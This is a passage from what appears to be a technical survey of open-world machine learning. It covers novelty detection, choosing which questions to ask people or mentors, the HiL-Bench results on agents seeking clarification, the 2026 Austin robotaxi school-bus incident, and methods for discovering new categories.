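Novelty detection also affects how well a system recognises what it has already learned. Kim and colleagues considered systems that learn classes in successive groups. Such a system must identify both an input's group and its class within that group. If it gets the group right 80% of the time and, when it does, gets the class right 95% of the time, its overall accuracy is 76%. To identify the group, each group's part of the system must recognise inputs from the other groups as foreign. Kim and colleagues proved that learning classes in sequence requires good detection of this kind. They also warn that detection errors carry over into whatever the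 system learns next.

Gupta and colleagues tested more than 450 combinations of continual-learning methods and novelty detectors. Their networks learned CIFAR-100 in 5, 10 or 20 steps, and classes not yet taught served as the new ones. With some exceptions, simple scores based on the classifier's output, such as the highest logit, were the most reliable. Mahalanobis distance usually did much worse. Each round of training shifts the network's features, so distances from stored class averages become misleading. The most accurate classifier was not always the best at detecting novelty.

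One remedy is to freeze the part of the network that produces features. *Continual Out-of-Distribution Detection with Analytic Neural Collapse* (Momeni, Xiao and Liu, 2026) starts with a network trained on a large general collection of images. The method passes the network's features through a fixed random expansion, then applies a formula that moves all examples of a class towards a single point and spreads the points for different classes evenly. An input far from every point is probably new. To add a class, the method updates some running totals and solves the formula again. It does not retrain the network, so it cannot overwrite what the network learned earlier.

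They tested the method on four datasets, each split into ten groups of classes that the system learned in turn. In a second set of tests, the new images came from a different dataset. The table gives results for one of the two pretrained networks they used. The last column shows how many familiar images the system flags as new when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the new ones.

| Known classes | New images | AUROC | Familiar images flagged |
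|---|---|---|---|
| everyday objects | greyscale clothing | 0.97 | 19% |
| everyday objects | places | 0.88 | 51% |
| everyday objects | other everyday objects | 0.87 | 55% |
| bird species | other bird species | 0.83 | 66% |
| car models | other car models | 0.82 | 76% |
| drawings and other renditions | renditions of other things | 0.79 | 81% |

Detection becomes harder the more closely the new images resemble the known ones, which is consistent with Fang and colleagues' distinction between distant and nearby novelty. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that existing detectors often struggle with new classes similar in meaning to known ones.

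Across the four tests with classes from the same dataset, Momeni and colleagues' method had an average AUROC of 0.83, against 0.80 for the best existing method. When it caught 95% of new images, it also flagged about 70% of familiar ones. At those rates, the car in the earlier example would raise 95 real alarms and about 69,600 false ones in its 100,000 scenes. Telling apart similar bird species or car models is an unusually hard test, and driving rarely requires it. Still, even with an AUROC above 0.8, a method can be useless as an alarm if it must catch nearly everything new.

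*Uncertainty Quantification in Continual Open-World Learning* (Rios, Sydir and colleagues, 2024) studied a more realistic stream, in which the system receives a batch of unlabelled images at each step, two-thirds from classes it knows and one-third from several new classes. A frozen network extracts the features of each image. For each class, the system learns a compressed description from which it can rebuild the features of typical members. A large rebuilding error means an image fits the class badly.

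The system first picks out the images that fit every known class badly and sorts them into provisional new classes. It then scores each image again:

novelty score = smallest error for any known class ÷ error for the provisional new class

An image's score is its first error divided by its second. An image with errors of 8 and 2 scores 4 and is probably new, while one with errors of 3 and 3 scores 1 and is ambiguous. People label a few images (1.25% in the main tests), and the system repeats the process with better descriptions of the new classes.

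Across five datasets and three pretrained networks, the average AUROC was 0.85, or 0.79 without any human labels. Two earlier detectors that also used no labels scored 0.71. Scores based on the classifier's output reached only about 0.58, even with the same labelling budget. They had done much better in Gupta and colleagues' tests, and Rios and colleagues suggest that forgetting and earlier labelling errors had damaged the classifier.

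The results of Rios and colleagues are not directly comparable with those of Momeni and colleagues. In the Rios experiments, the detector processes a batch containing examples of the new classes before the test begins. A company could process such a batch overnight, using recordings from its fleet, but a car that meets something for the first time has no such batch. The method also assumes that known classes keep their usual appearance, so snow or poor light could make familiar things look new. The researchers leave that problem to future work.

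### New appearance and new consequences

The benchmarks above define novelty by appearance or class, but a situation category depends on whether the same predictions and response still fit. A situation can be new by one of these standards and not the other. For example, a detector may rate a newspaper drifting across the road as highly unusual, but a driver seeing this for the first time can keep going as usual.

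The opposite error, failing to notice that a situation is new, is more dangerous. Dietterich includes a flat tyre and a loss of power steering among the novelties that an open world can produce. Neither necessarily changes the camera image. If two situations produce the same input, any score computed from that input alone is the same for both, so no threshold can separate them.

A system can detect that a situation is new from its world model's prediction error. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes on a road that looks wet but is icy. Its world model predicts that it will lose 6 metres per second every second, but it loses only 2. After half a second, its predicted speed is 12 metres per second and its actual speed is 14. If the model's predictions are normally accurate to within 0.3 metres per second, an error of 2 is a clear sign that something has changed.

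However, the warning comes late. The car's predicted stopping distance was 19 metres, but it has already travelled 7 metres while braking and needs another 49. Braking lightly earlier would have revealed the ice while there was still room to stop. When a system cannot tell from appearance which situation it is in, it may have to take a small, safe action to find out.

A system that uses prediction error to detect new situations should also compare each error with the errors it usually makes in similar conditions. Blowing leaves, for example, never match a forecast exactly, so a system that treated every mismatch as novelty would raise false alarms whenever it observed them.

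A good outcome can also hide a problem. In an example from Dietterich, a car must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian jumps out of its way, and the car records that it kept the required distance. To recognise the near miss, the system has to estimate what would have happened if the pedestrian had not jumped. A world model can do this by rerunning the scene with the pedestrian continuing at the same speed.

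Some mistakes pass all of these checks. When a robotaxi moves off while a school bus is still loading, usually no child steps out, and what happens next matches the car's prediction. The bus looks like any other school bus, and a replay of the scene shows no collision. To find the error, the system needs an explicit rule to check its behaviour against, or someone who knows the rule to point out the mistake.

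## Deciding what to ask, and whom

A person can often settle a case that a system's own checks cannot, but people's time is limited, so the system has to choose its questions. Some questions can wait days for an answer, as when a robotaxi company sends recordings to labellers and uses their labels in the next release. Others need an answer before the system acts, as when a car has stopped in front of a bus and has to decide whether to move. The main concern with recordings is how many labels the company pays for, while with a car waiting in the road it is whether the car asks at all and whether the answer is right.

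### Rules for choosing a question

The simplest rule, *uncertainty sampling*, picks the case whose category the model predicts with the least confidence. With two possible categories, that is the case whose predicted probability for each category is closest to 50%. Another rule, *query by committee*, picks the case on which the predictions of several models differ most. Some novelty detectors use the same signal.

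The two rules differ on cases that nobody could settle. Suppose a recording is so dark that even an expert can't tell whether a bus's stop arm is out, and every model gives a probability of 50%. Uncertainty sampling sends the recording to a labeller, who can only guess. The committee rule skips it because the models all agree.

*Expected information gain* puts a number on this difference. It measures uncertainty by entropy, written H. For a yes-or-no matter with probability p:

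H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and 0 when the matter is certain. The expected gain from asking about a case x is:

gain(x) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | x) × H(θ | x, y), summed over the possible answers y

Here θ is whatever the system wants to find out, such as which of its models is right. In words, the gain is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by how likely it is. Suppose a system has two equally credible models, and each gives a probability that a bus is loading:

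| Model A | Model B | Average | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 1 bit |

Uncertainty sampling on the average probability treats all three cases alike.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models. It scores a question by how much the exchange raises the probability the model assigns to the user's real goal. Suppose a customer with four open orders writes "cancel my order", and each order is equally likely. Asking "Which one?" gains 2 bits of information, while asking "Is it the latest one?" gains only 0.81. In this method, the agent asks only if it expects the answer both to reduce its uncertainty and to improve what it does next.

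The second condition matters because an answer, like a new category, is worth getting only if it might change the action. In the earlier school-bus example, the penalty was 1 for a needless wait and 500 for passing a loading bus. A car that puts the chance of a loading bus at 50% will wait, with an average penalty of 0.5. At 0.5% it will also wait, because that is above the 0.2% threshold, and the average penalty is 0.995. A perfect answer would remove the penalty in either case, so it is worth about twice as much at 0.5% as at 50%, although it carries only 0.05 bits of information instead of 1.

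### Ten labels or a thousand

A system can learn a category from fewer labels if it chooses its questions well. Suppose an office-cleaning robot has to learn how full a bin must be, on a scale from 0 to 1, before staff want it emptied. The robot first asks about a bin at 0.5. If the answer is "leave it", the boundary is higher, and the robot asks about 0.75. Each answer halves the remaining range. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten answers locate the boundary to within 0.001.

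If the robot asks about random bins instead, the boundary lies between the closest labelled bins on either side of it. After n labels, the gap between those bins averages about 2/n, so narrowing it to 0.001 takes about 2,000 labels. Narrowing it to one millionth takes about 2 million random labels, or 20 if the robot chooses which bins to ask about.

The robot can ask about a bin at 0.75 only if it has a recording of one, so the method suits companies with large fleets, which collect far more recordings than they could pay anyone to label.

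### When choosing stops helping

The halving trick works because each answer rules out half of the possibilities, but when a category is rare, an answer may rule out almost none. Suppose one bin in 1,000 holds confidential papers that the robot must not touch. Learning that one bin is ordinary reveals almost nothing about which bins are confidential, and the robot would need labels for about 3,000 randomly chosen bins to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one confidential bin. A novelty alarm can shorten the search, but only if the confidential bins look different from the ordinary ones.

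Wrong labels do even more damage, because a single error sends the halving search into the wrong half for good. If staff answer wrongly 10% of the time, the chance that all ten answers are right is only 35%. Asking each question five times and taking the majority raises this to about 92%, but requires 50 labels. Both figures assume that errors are independent and no more common near the boundary, but that is where people hesitate. Where opinion is really divided, the robot has to estimate the proportion of people who say "empty it". By a standard formula, this takes up to 738 answers for an estimate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

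A model's confident mistakes are harder to fix because uncertainty sampling doesn't select them for review. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Mundt, Hong and colleagues, 2020) also describes this overconfidence on unknown inputs. If a car's network gives an unfamiliar kind of school bus a 99.9% chance of being a delivery van, that recording goes near the bottom of the review list. The recordings at the top may not be useful either. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* warns that picking the most ambiguous questions can yield "weird" ones instead of informative ones. The most uncertain recordings may also be near-copies of each other, such as a thousand frames from the same minute of fog.

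One remedy is to request labels for more than one reason. In image experiments, Rios and colleagues split the labels evenly between clearly new cases and cases that could be either new or familiar, and this worked better than the alternatives they tried. Neither half includes an unfamiliar bus that the detector confidently mistakes for a van. To find such errors, a company also has to label some recordings at random, including ones that the system classifies with confidence.

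### Knowing what it knows

A system that needs an answer before it acts can't choose which case comes next. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out a standard for learners in this position. At each step the environment presents an input, which may be the most difficult one available, and the learner either predicts the output or outputs "I don't know".

- A prediction must be within ε of the truth. One prediction outside that margin fails the whole run, and the chance of a failed run must be no more than δ.
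- After an "I don't know", the learner sees the correct output, possibly with noise. The number of times it may say this has a fixed limit, B(ε, δ), however long the run lasts.

If there are finitely many possible rules and the answers are free of noise, a simple method meets the standard. The learner keeps a list of every rule that fits the evidence. When all the rules on the list agree about an input, it predicts what they predict. When they disagree, it outputs "I don't know" and crosses off the rules that the answer contradicts. Each answer removes at least one rule, so a list of N rules needs at most N − 1 answers. In Li and colleagues' example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second regular is there to keep the peace. With ten regulars, there are 90 ways to assign these two roles, so the owner says "I don't know" at most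 89 times. An owner who memorised the outcome for every possible group might need 1,024 answers.

Refusing to guess can prevent an error that more experience wouldn't correct. Li and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly chooses among three routes, where the cost of each stretch depends on three features with unknown weights. The agent tries the middle route, which costs 13, and settles on weights that fit everything it has seen. Those weights predict a cost of 14 for the top route, so the agent keeps taking the middle one and never discovers that the top one costs 12. A learner that knows what it knows would detect that the top route includes a type of stretch whose cost can't be worked out from the others, and would try that route.

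But a learner that never guesses can need many more answers. Suppose the cleaning robot knows that the boundary is at one of 1,000 positions. If it can choose its questions, it needs ten. If it takes bins as they come and may guess, it can follow the majority of the remaining positions. Each mistake then rules out at least half of them, so it makes at most nine mistakes. If it may never be wrong and each bin is slightly fuller than the last, every answer rules out just one position, and it may have to ask 999 times. Li and colleagues give a more extreme case, rules of the form "all of these conditions must hold". With 40 conditions to choose from, a learner that may guess makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong could need on the order of a million answers. Later researchers have studied learners that make a limited number of mistakes in order to ask fewer questions.

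The guarantee of accuracy also depends on the true rule being on the list. If it isn't, the remaining rules may agree on a wrong prediction, and the learner will make it without signaling uncertainty. The framework therefore keeps a version of the closed-world assumption.

### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

Treating every inaccurate answer as a failure is too strict for most jobs, since a robot can empty a bin too early without much harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, weigh a mistake by the chance that it does irreparable harm. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ for a step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that step. The chance of getting through all T steps is therefore a product:

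μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Products are unforgiving. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps.

The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of getting through all the steps minus its own. As T grows, the regret should fall to zero, and so should the share of steps on which the agent asks. The agent never observes the payoffs, because a driver who gets home safely doesn't learn how likely a crash was. Instead, Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*:

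|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and L is a constant. If the agent faces x and copies what the mentor did in a similar situation x′, the loss of safety is at most proportional to the distance between x and x′. Whether this is realistic depends on how the agent measures distance. A bus with its stop arm out differs by only a few pixels from one with the arm folded, but the two call for opposite actions, so the agent needs features that place them far apart.

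Their first theorem is that, in the worst case, any agent whose share of questions falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. To prove it, they divide the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is right, and the answer in one section gives no clue about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has no information about at least 9,000 sections and picks the wrong action in about half of them. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 75,000.

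The positive theorem excludes worlds as patternless as that. It requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of limited complexity, with a finite *VC dimension*. This is the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. For the cleaning robot's threshold it is 1, since no threshold tells the robot to empty the emptier of two bins and leave the fuller one. The inputs must also be spread out to some degree. If an opponent could pick each bin exactly, it could keep presenting one in the middle of the range still in doubt. (Plaut and colleagues also cover exactly chosen inputs, but only for a narrower set of policy classes that excludes thresholds.)

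Under these assumptions, they give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both fall to zero. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weight of any that disagrees with the mentor. It asks in two circumstances:

- at random, with a small fixed probability, whether or not the case seems difficult;
- whenever the proposed action has no close precedent, meaning that the mentor has never shown that same action for a similar input.

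The random questions can expose mistakes the system is confident about. The check for precedents is stricter than ordinary novelty detection. Before passing a bus, a car has to find a similar case in which the mentor passed, and cases in which the mentor waited don't count, no matter how many there are.

The speed of learning depends heavily on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound on regret after T steps shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)). After a million steps with one feature, the bounds are 0.01 and 10%. With ten features they are 0.52 and 72%, and the second bound would take 10⁴² steps to reach 10%. An agent in an orderly world could do far better than these upper bounds, but they are too loose to use for planning staffing.

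Without a mentor, an agent needs some other assumption to have any guarantee. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two untried actions. One leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. It risks the low reward if it tries one, and may miss the high reward if it tries neither. Other researchers avoid the problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, or that the agent knows from the start which actions are safe. Plaut and colleagues argue that neither assumption is realistic for something like a robotic vehicle, which can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They also extend the earlier result from avoiding catastrophe to doing the job well. With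 a mentor and similar assumptions, an agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rare, even if some mistakes are permanent and the agent is never reset.

Both guarantees are relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor learns to be about as careless. The 2024 paper acknowledges this and suggests that avoiding the application may be better if no mentor is almost always safe.

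### Whether agents ask when they should

Agents built on language models already have tools for asking people questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at the data-labelling company Scale AI tested whether agents use these tools at the right time. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each. One database task was to find the number of "quick pit stops", with "quick" left undefined. The agent could question a simulated colleague, which gave a missing fact if asked about it and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

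They tested four leading models from early 2026. The first two columns of numbers show the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Solved with all facts given | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts it obtained | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database tasks* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
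| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| *Programming tasks* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The drop is so steep partly because missing one fact is enough to fail a task. An agent that obtains each of four facts 61% of the time gets all four in 14% of attempts. The researchers also kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, so the figures overstate how often failing to ask would ruin ordinary work. Even so, these models usually filled a gap with an assumption instead of asking.

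The models failed in different ways. The GPT models usually went straight to work without asking, while Gemini often asked broad questions on the database tasks. Many gaps appeared only during the work, so asking everything at the start would not have solved the problem. When Claude could read the description of a database task but not explore the database, the share of missing facts it obtained fell from 61% to 11%.

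Trinh and colleagues score how well an agent asks questions with the harmonic mean of the last two columns, which penalises an agent that asks about everything. An agent that obtained 80% of the facts by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, would score 14.5%. They trained a smaller model, with 32 billion weights, to raise this score. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between the two kinds of task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reports several uncertainty scores with each action. These scores can help only if they rise when the agent is wrong, and a confidently wrong agent may report low ones.

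The simulated colleague works from a fixed list of correct answers, so the benchmark tests only whether an agent asks. It doesn't test how the agent handles a wrong answer, such as the one a robotaxi in Austin received when it asked.

### Austin, 12 January 2026

At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus travelling west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and an eastbound turning lane. It has no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what followed, largely from video.

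An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a prompt to the company's remote assistance service: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, this time in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo car, and none crashed.

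This account is preliminary, and the NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released it in March 2026. The event happened about two months after Waymo finished installing a software fix for passing school buses. NHTSA is reviewing whether that fix was adequate, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

By the standards of the previous sections, the car did well at first, because it stopped and asked before acting. But asking only helps if the oracle is right, and the agent's answer was wrong. The wording of the prompt may have contributed to the error, since it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off, and the car couldn't tell which. The agent may also have taken a cue from the drivers who were passing the bus, although the NTSB doesn't say what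 the agent saw or why they gave that answer.

Waymo describes its agents as advisers. In *Advice, not control* (2026), published five weeks after the Austin event, the company says that its cars can use or reject what an agent tells them. It also told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that its system is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions. Other companies give similar assurances. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that its vehicles act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office on the replies of seven companies, argues that the Austin event casts doubt on these assurances.

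The assurances may be accurate and still not cover this case. If an agent suggests a path that runs into a cyclist, the car can compare the path with what its sensors detect and refuse. In Austin, the agent instead told the car that no school bus was loading. Once the car accepted this, a check on the path alone gave it no reason to refuse, because the road ahead was clear and there was no collision to predict.

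The senator's office also asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information, or whether the agent lacked a US driving licence. Neither seems likely. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay from its US centres at about 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove off. The agent was in Michigan, while the agents Waymo allows to hold foreign licences work in the Philippines.

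### Allowing for wrong answers

How far a car should trust an answer depends on what it believed before it asked. Take the earlier penalties again, and suppose the car has seen flashing lights and puts the chance of a loading bus at 90%. An agent who is right 99% of the time says "No". By Bayes' rule:

new odds = 9 × (0.01 ÷ 0.99) = 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%

That is about 40 times the 0.2% threshold, so the car should keep waiting. If it had started with only a 1% suspicion, the same "No" would lower the probability to about 0.01%, and it could go. An agent can therefore be reliable enough to rule out a weak suspicion but not to overrule strong evidence from the car's cameras.

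The average penalties show how much damage simple obedience can do:

| What the car does | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Waits without asking | 0.10 |
| Asks one agent and obeys | 4.50 |
| Asks two agents and passes only if both say "No"; their errors are independent | 0.05 |
| The same, but half of each agent's errors have a cause that affects both | 2.26 |

With one agent, the car would do 45 times better not to ask. A second agent helps a great deal if the two err independently. But two agents who watch the same poor video and read the same confusing prompt will often make the same mistake, so the second opinion helps much less than it appears to. A company can make their errors more independent by showing the second agent a different camera view or wording the question differently. Asking "Is this a school bus?" and "Is its stop arm out?" separately would also show where the agent and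 the sensors disagree.

The simplest safeguard is a cautious default. A car that receives the answer "Yes, it's loading" can act on it at once, since the worst result is a needless wait. If the answer is "No" while the car's cameras still show a stop arm, the car can stay where it is until the arm folds in or a more senior agent takes over. The companies already have defaults for when no reply comes. According to Aurora, a lorry that gets no reply makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A wrong answer needs its own default, because nothing marks it as a failure of communication. Waiting also becomes a bigger problem the longer it lasts. If a bus has broken down with its arm stuck out, a person will eventually need to tell the car so.

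*Proactive learning*, which Donmez and Carbonell proposed in 2008, chooses the question and the oracle together to get the most value within a budget. Ordinary active learning assumes a single oracle that is always right, always answers and charges the same for every question. Proactive learning allows for several oracles that differ in accuracy and price, make more mistakes on harder questions, and sometimes decline to answer. Waymo's service does part of this by matching each request to an agent with the right certification.

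A system that allows for oracle error needs an estimate of the error rate. If there is a 90% chance that a bus is loading, one agent's "No" would justify passing only if agents missed fewer than about 1 in 4,500 loading buses. To show this with 95% confidence, a company would have to test its agents on about 13,500 loading buses and find no misses. Cars mostly ask about unclear scenes, so the test cases would have to be just as hard. Labellers who work on recordings also make mistakes, but a company can have several people label the same clip and resolve their disagreements before training on the result.

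The number of wrong answers the cars receive also depends on how often they request help. At an error rate of 1%, a fleet that sends 1,000 requests a week gets 10 wrong answers, and one that sends 100,000 gets 1,000. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, and says the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies. Waymo does not publish the number of requests, and Markey's office reports that all seven companies declined to say how often their agents step in.

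## Creating, splitting and merging categories

An answer from an oracle settles one case. To handle the next such case without asking, the system needs a category for it, with a membership test, a prediction, a response and a memory. Suppose a robotaxi fleet starts to meet small delivery robots that roll along the pavement and cross at junctions. Turning those encounters into a category typically takes five steps:

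1. *Buffer.* The cars save the cases that their novelty detectors flag. One odd case could be a sensor fault, so nothing else happens until there are more.
2. *Cluster.* An algorithm groups the saved cases by their features. A common one, *k-means*, starts with k provisional centres, assigns each case to the nearest, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
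3. *Check against known categories.* Some groups turn out to be familiar things in fog or at an odd angle. These become extra training examples for the old category.
4. *Name.* A person looks at a sample from each remaining group and names it or discards it.
5. *Attach a response.* Engineers decide what the car should expect from members of the group and what it should do.

A self-driving car could use the label "cluster 41" as easily as "delivery robot", but people need the name to write or check a rule about the category. Choosing how to respond to the new category takes information that the cluster doesn't contain, because a group of similar images doesn't show how the car should behave. As a stopgap, the car can use its response to the most similar known category. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* describes a vision method that finds new categories and measures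 how similar each one is to a known category. But a delivery robot may look most like a litter bin, and a car that used its prediction for bins would expect the robot to stay where it is.

### The Chinese restaurant process

K-means needs someone to choose the number of groups, which nobody knows in advance. The *Chinese restaurant process* lets the number grow. In an imaginary restaurant with unlimited tables, each new customer usually joins a table, with a preference for crowded ones, but sometimes starts another. For a system that has already sorted n cases, nᵢ of them into category i:

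prior probability of category i = nᵢ ÷ (n + α)

prior probability of a new category = α ÷ (n + α)

The weight α sets how readily new categories appear. The system multiplies each prior by a likelihood, which measures how well the category explains the case, and rescales the results to add up to one. In this example α is 1:

| Category | Count or weight | Likelihood | Product | Posterior probability |
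|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked vehicle | 12 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 15% |
| Pedestrian | 8 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 21% |
| New category | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 64% |

Before the system looked at the case, the probability of a new category was only 1 in 21. The system still chooses a new category because neither existing one fits the case well. If α were 0.1, the probability of a new category after the system looked at the case would be 15%, and the system would classify the delivery robot as a pedestrian.

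The rule also makes new categories rarer as experience accumulates. With α at 1, and ignoring likelihoods, the expected number of categories is about 7 after 1,000 cases and about 14 after a million. Once one category holds a million ordinary cases, a new category has to explain the next case a million times better to be chosen instead. The assumption that new categories become rarer is a poor one for a city where a company has just put 500 delivery robots on the pavements, so engineers may need to raise α when they know conditions have changed.

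### Robots that sort changes in their own bodies

*Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (Nagabandi, Finn and Levine, 2018) used this rule to let simulated robots detect changes in how their bodies responded to commands. Each category was a separate neural network used as a world model. At every time step, the method estimated each model's probability by scoring how well it had predicted the last few movements and multiplying that score by the model's share of past experience. It then updated each model in proportion to its probability and planned the next action with the most probable one.

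A new category has no past cases from which to estimate its likelihood, so the method trained a candidate model on a few nearby moments and scored it on different ones. Scoring it on its own training data would have given it an unfair advantage. The method kept the candidate only if it was more probable than every existing model. All candidates started from weights that earlier training had made easy to adapt in a few updates.

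The method used one model for all the hilly ground, although a person might have put uphill and downhill in separate categories. When the researchers introduced motor faults or disabled legs for 500 steps at a time, it created separate models and returned to the right one when an old condition came back. A simpler method that kept updating a single model coped with a constant fault, but its normal walking got worse each time the crawling robot alternated between normal and disabled legs. The first method therefore separated conditions by what the robot needed to predict. The experiments covered only a few conditions, all in simulation.

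The restaurant rule counts past cases but ignores their order. A motor that failed a second ago is probably still broken, even if it worked for hours before that. In *Task-Agnostic Online Reinforcement Learning with an Infinite Mixture of Gaussian Processes*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2020) added the assumption that conditions tend to persist. They also dropped the earlier training and tested their method on simulated driving and standard control problems.

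### New traffic scenarios and new road objects

Research on driving has also used the buffer-and-cluster approach. *Open-set Recognition based on the Combination of Deep Learning and Ensemble Method* (Balasubramanian, Kruber and colleagues, 2021) started with the first step, recognising that a scenario is unknown. The study extracted seven manoeuvres, such as a lane change or the car ahead cutting in, from drone recordings of German motorways. It trained a classifier on four of them and tested whether it would reject the other three. The classifier converted 1.8 seconds of traffic into features, and 200 decision trees used these to vote on the manoeuvre. A divided vote suggests that the manoeuvre is unfamiliar, because nearly all the trees usually agree on a familiar one.

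The classifier achieved an F-score of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for rejecting low-confidence predictions. The F-score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. With roundabout traffic as the unknown class, the classifier reached 0.93, presumably because motorway manoeuvres resemble each other more than they resemble roundabout driving.

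This classifier puts everything unfamiliar into a single "unknown" class. Two years later, in *Open-World Learning for Traffic Scenarios Categorisation* (2023), Balasubramanian, Wurst and colleagues added the steps needed to form new categories from unknown scenarios. Their system collects these scenarios in a buffer, applies outlier detection and clustering, and adds the resulting categories to the classifier. A generative model supplies artificial examples of the older categories so that the classifier keeps them. The researchers report that their method outperformed others on real and simulated data. The categories are for organising tests, and a car doesn't necessarily use them when driving.

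*Adaptive Neural Networks for Intelligent Data-Driven Development* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) describes a perception network for cars that labels every pixel of an image, starting with 19 classes of street object. A detector flags pixels that fit none of these classes. A person then decides which objects are worth learning and searches the flagged ones by typing a word such as "trailer" or picking an example image. The system retrieves similar objects and trains a small additional network on them, while the original network's weights stay frozen.

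The researchers added 16 classes this way. They measured *intersection over union*, which is the area shared by the prediction and the true object divided by the total area the two cover together. It averaged 80.3% on the original classes and 77.8% on the new ones. Results for the new classes ranged from 95.3% for rubbish bins to 54.6% for crutches, and small objects were generally harder.

Those averages describe the last step more than the whole pipeline. The detector's F-score was 0.80 on one set of obstacle recordings and 0.54 on the other, and the person who chooses never sees the objects it misses. The researchers also split the retrieved images at random into training and test sets. If frames from the same video ended up in both, the test was easier than a new street would be. Each additional network adds about 4% to the size of the original, so 16 separate networks add about two-thirds.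 Training several classes together would reduce the added size.

### How accurate category discovery is in 2026

In *generalized category discovery*, a harder version of the task, no person picks out the new classes. The model gets labelled images of some classes and an unlabelled collection that contains both those classes and new ones. It must recognise images of the known classes and group the rest.

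Since the new groups have no names, researchers must decide which group corresponds to which true class. The usual method matches all of the model's outputs to classes in the way that gives the most correct answers. *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can count errors as correct answers. In its example, a model puts 46 images of a new class into a known one, and 44 images of the known class into a new group. Only 12 images are in the right place, but the usual method swaps the two labels and counts 90 as correct.

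Their stricter scoring keeps the known labels fixed and matches only the new groups. The table shows results for GET, which had the best overall accuracy on four of these seven datasets among the methods they compared:

| Images | Known / new classes | Accuracy on known | Accuracy on new, usual scoring | Accuracy on new, strict scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 5 / 5 | 95% | 98% | 98% |
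| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 80 / 20 | 86% | 71% | 71% |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet-100) | 50 / 50 | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Bird species | 100 / 100 | 77% | 75% | 75% |
| Car models | 98 / 98 | 92% | 75% | 71% |
| Aircraft models | 50 / 50 | 68% | 58% | 56% |
| Dried plants | 341 / 342 | 79% | 41% | 17% |

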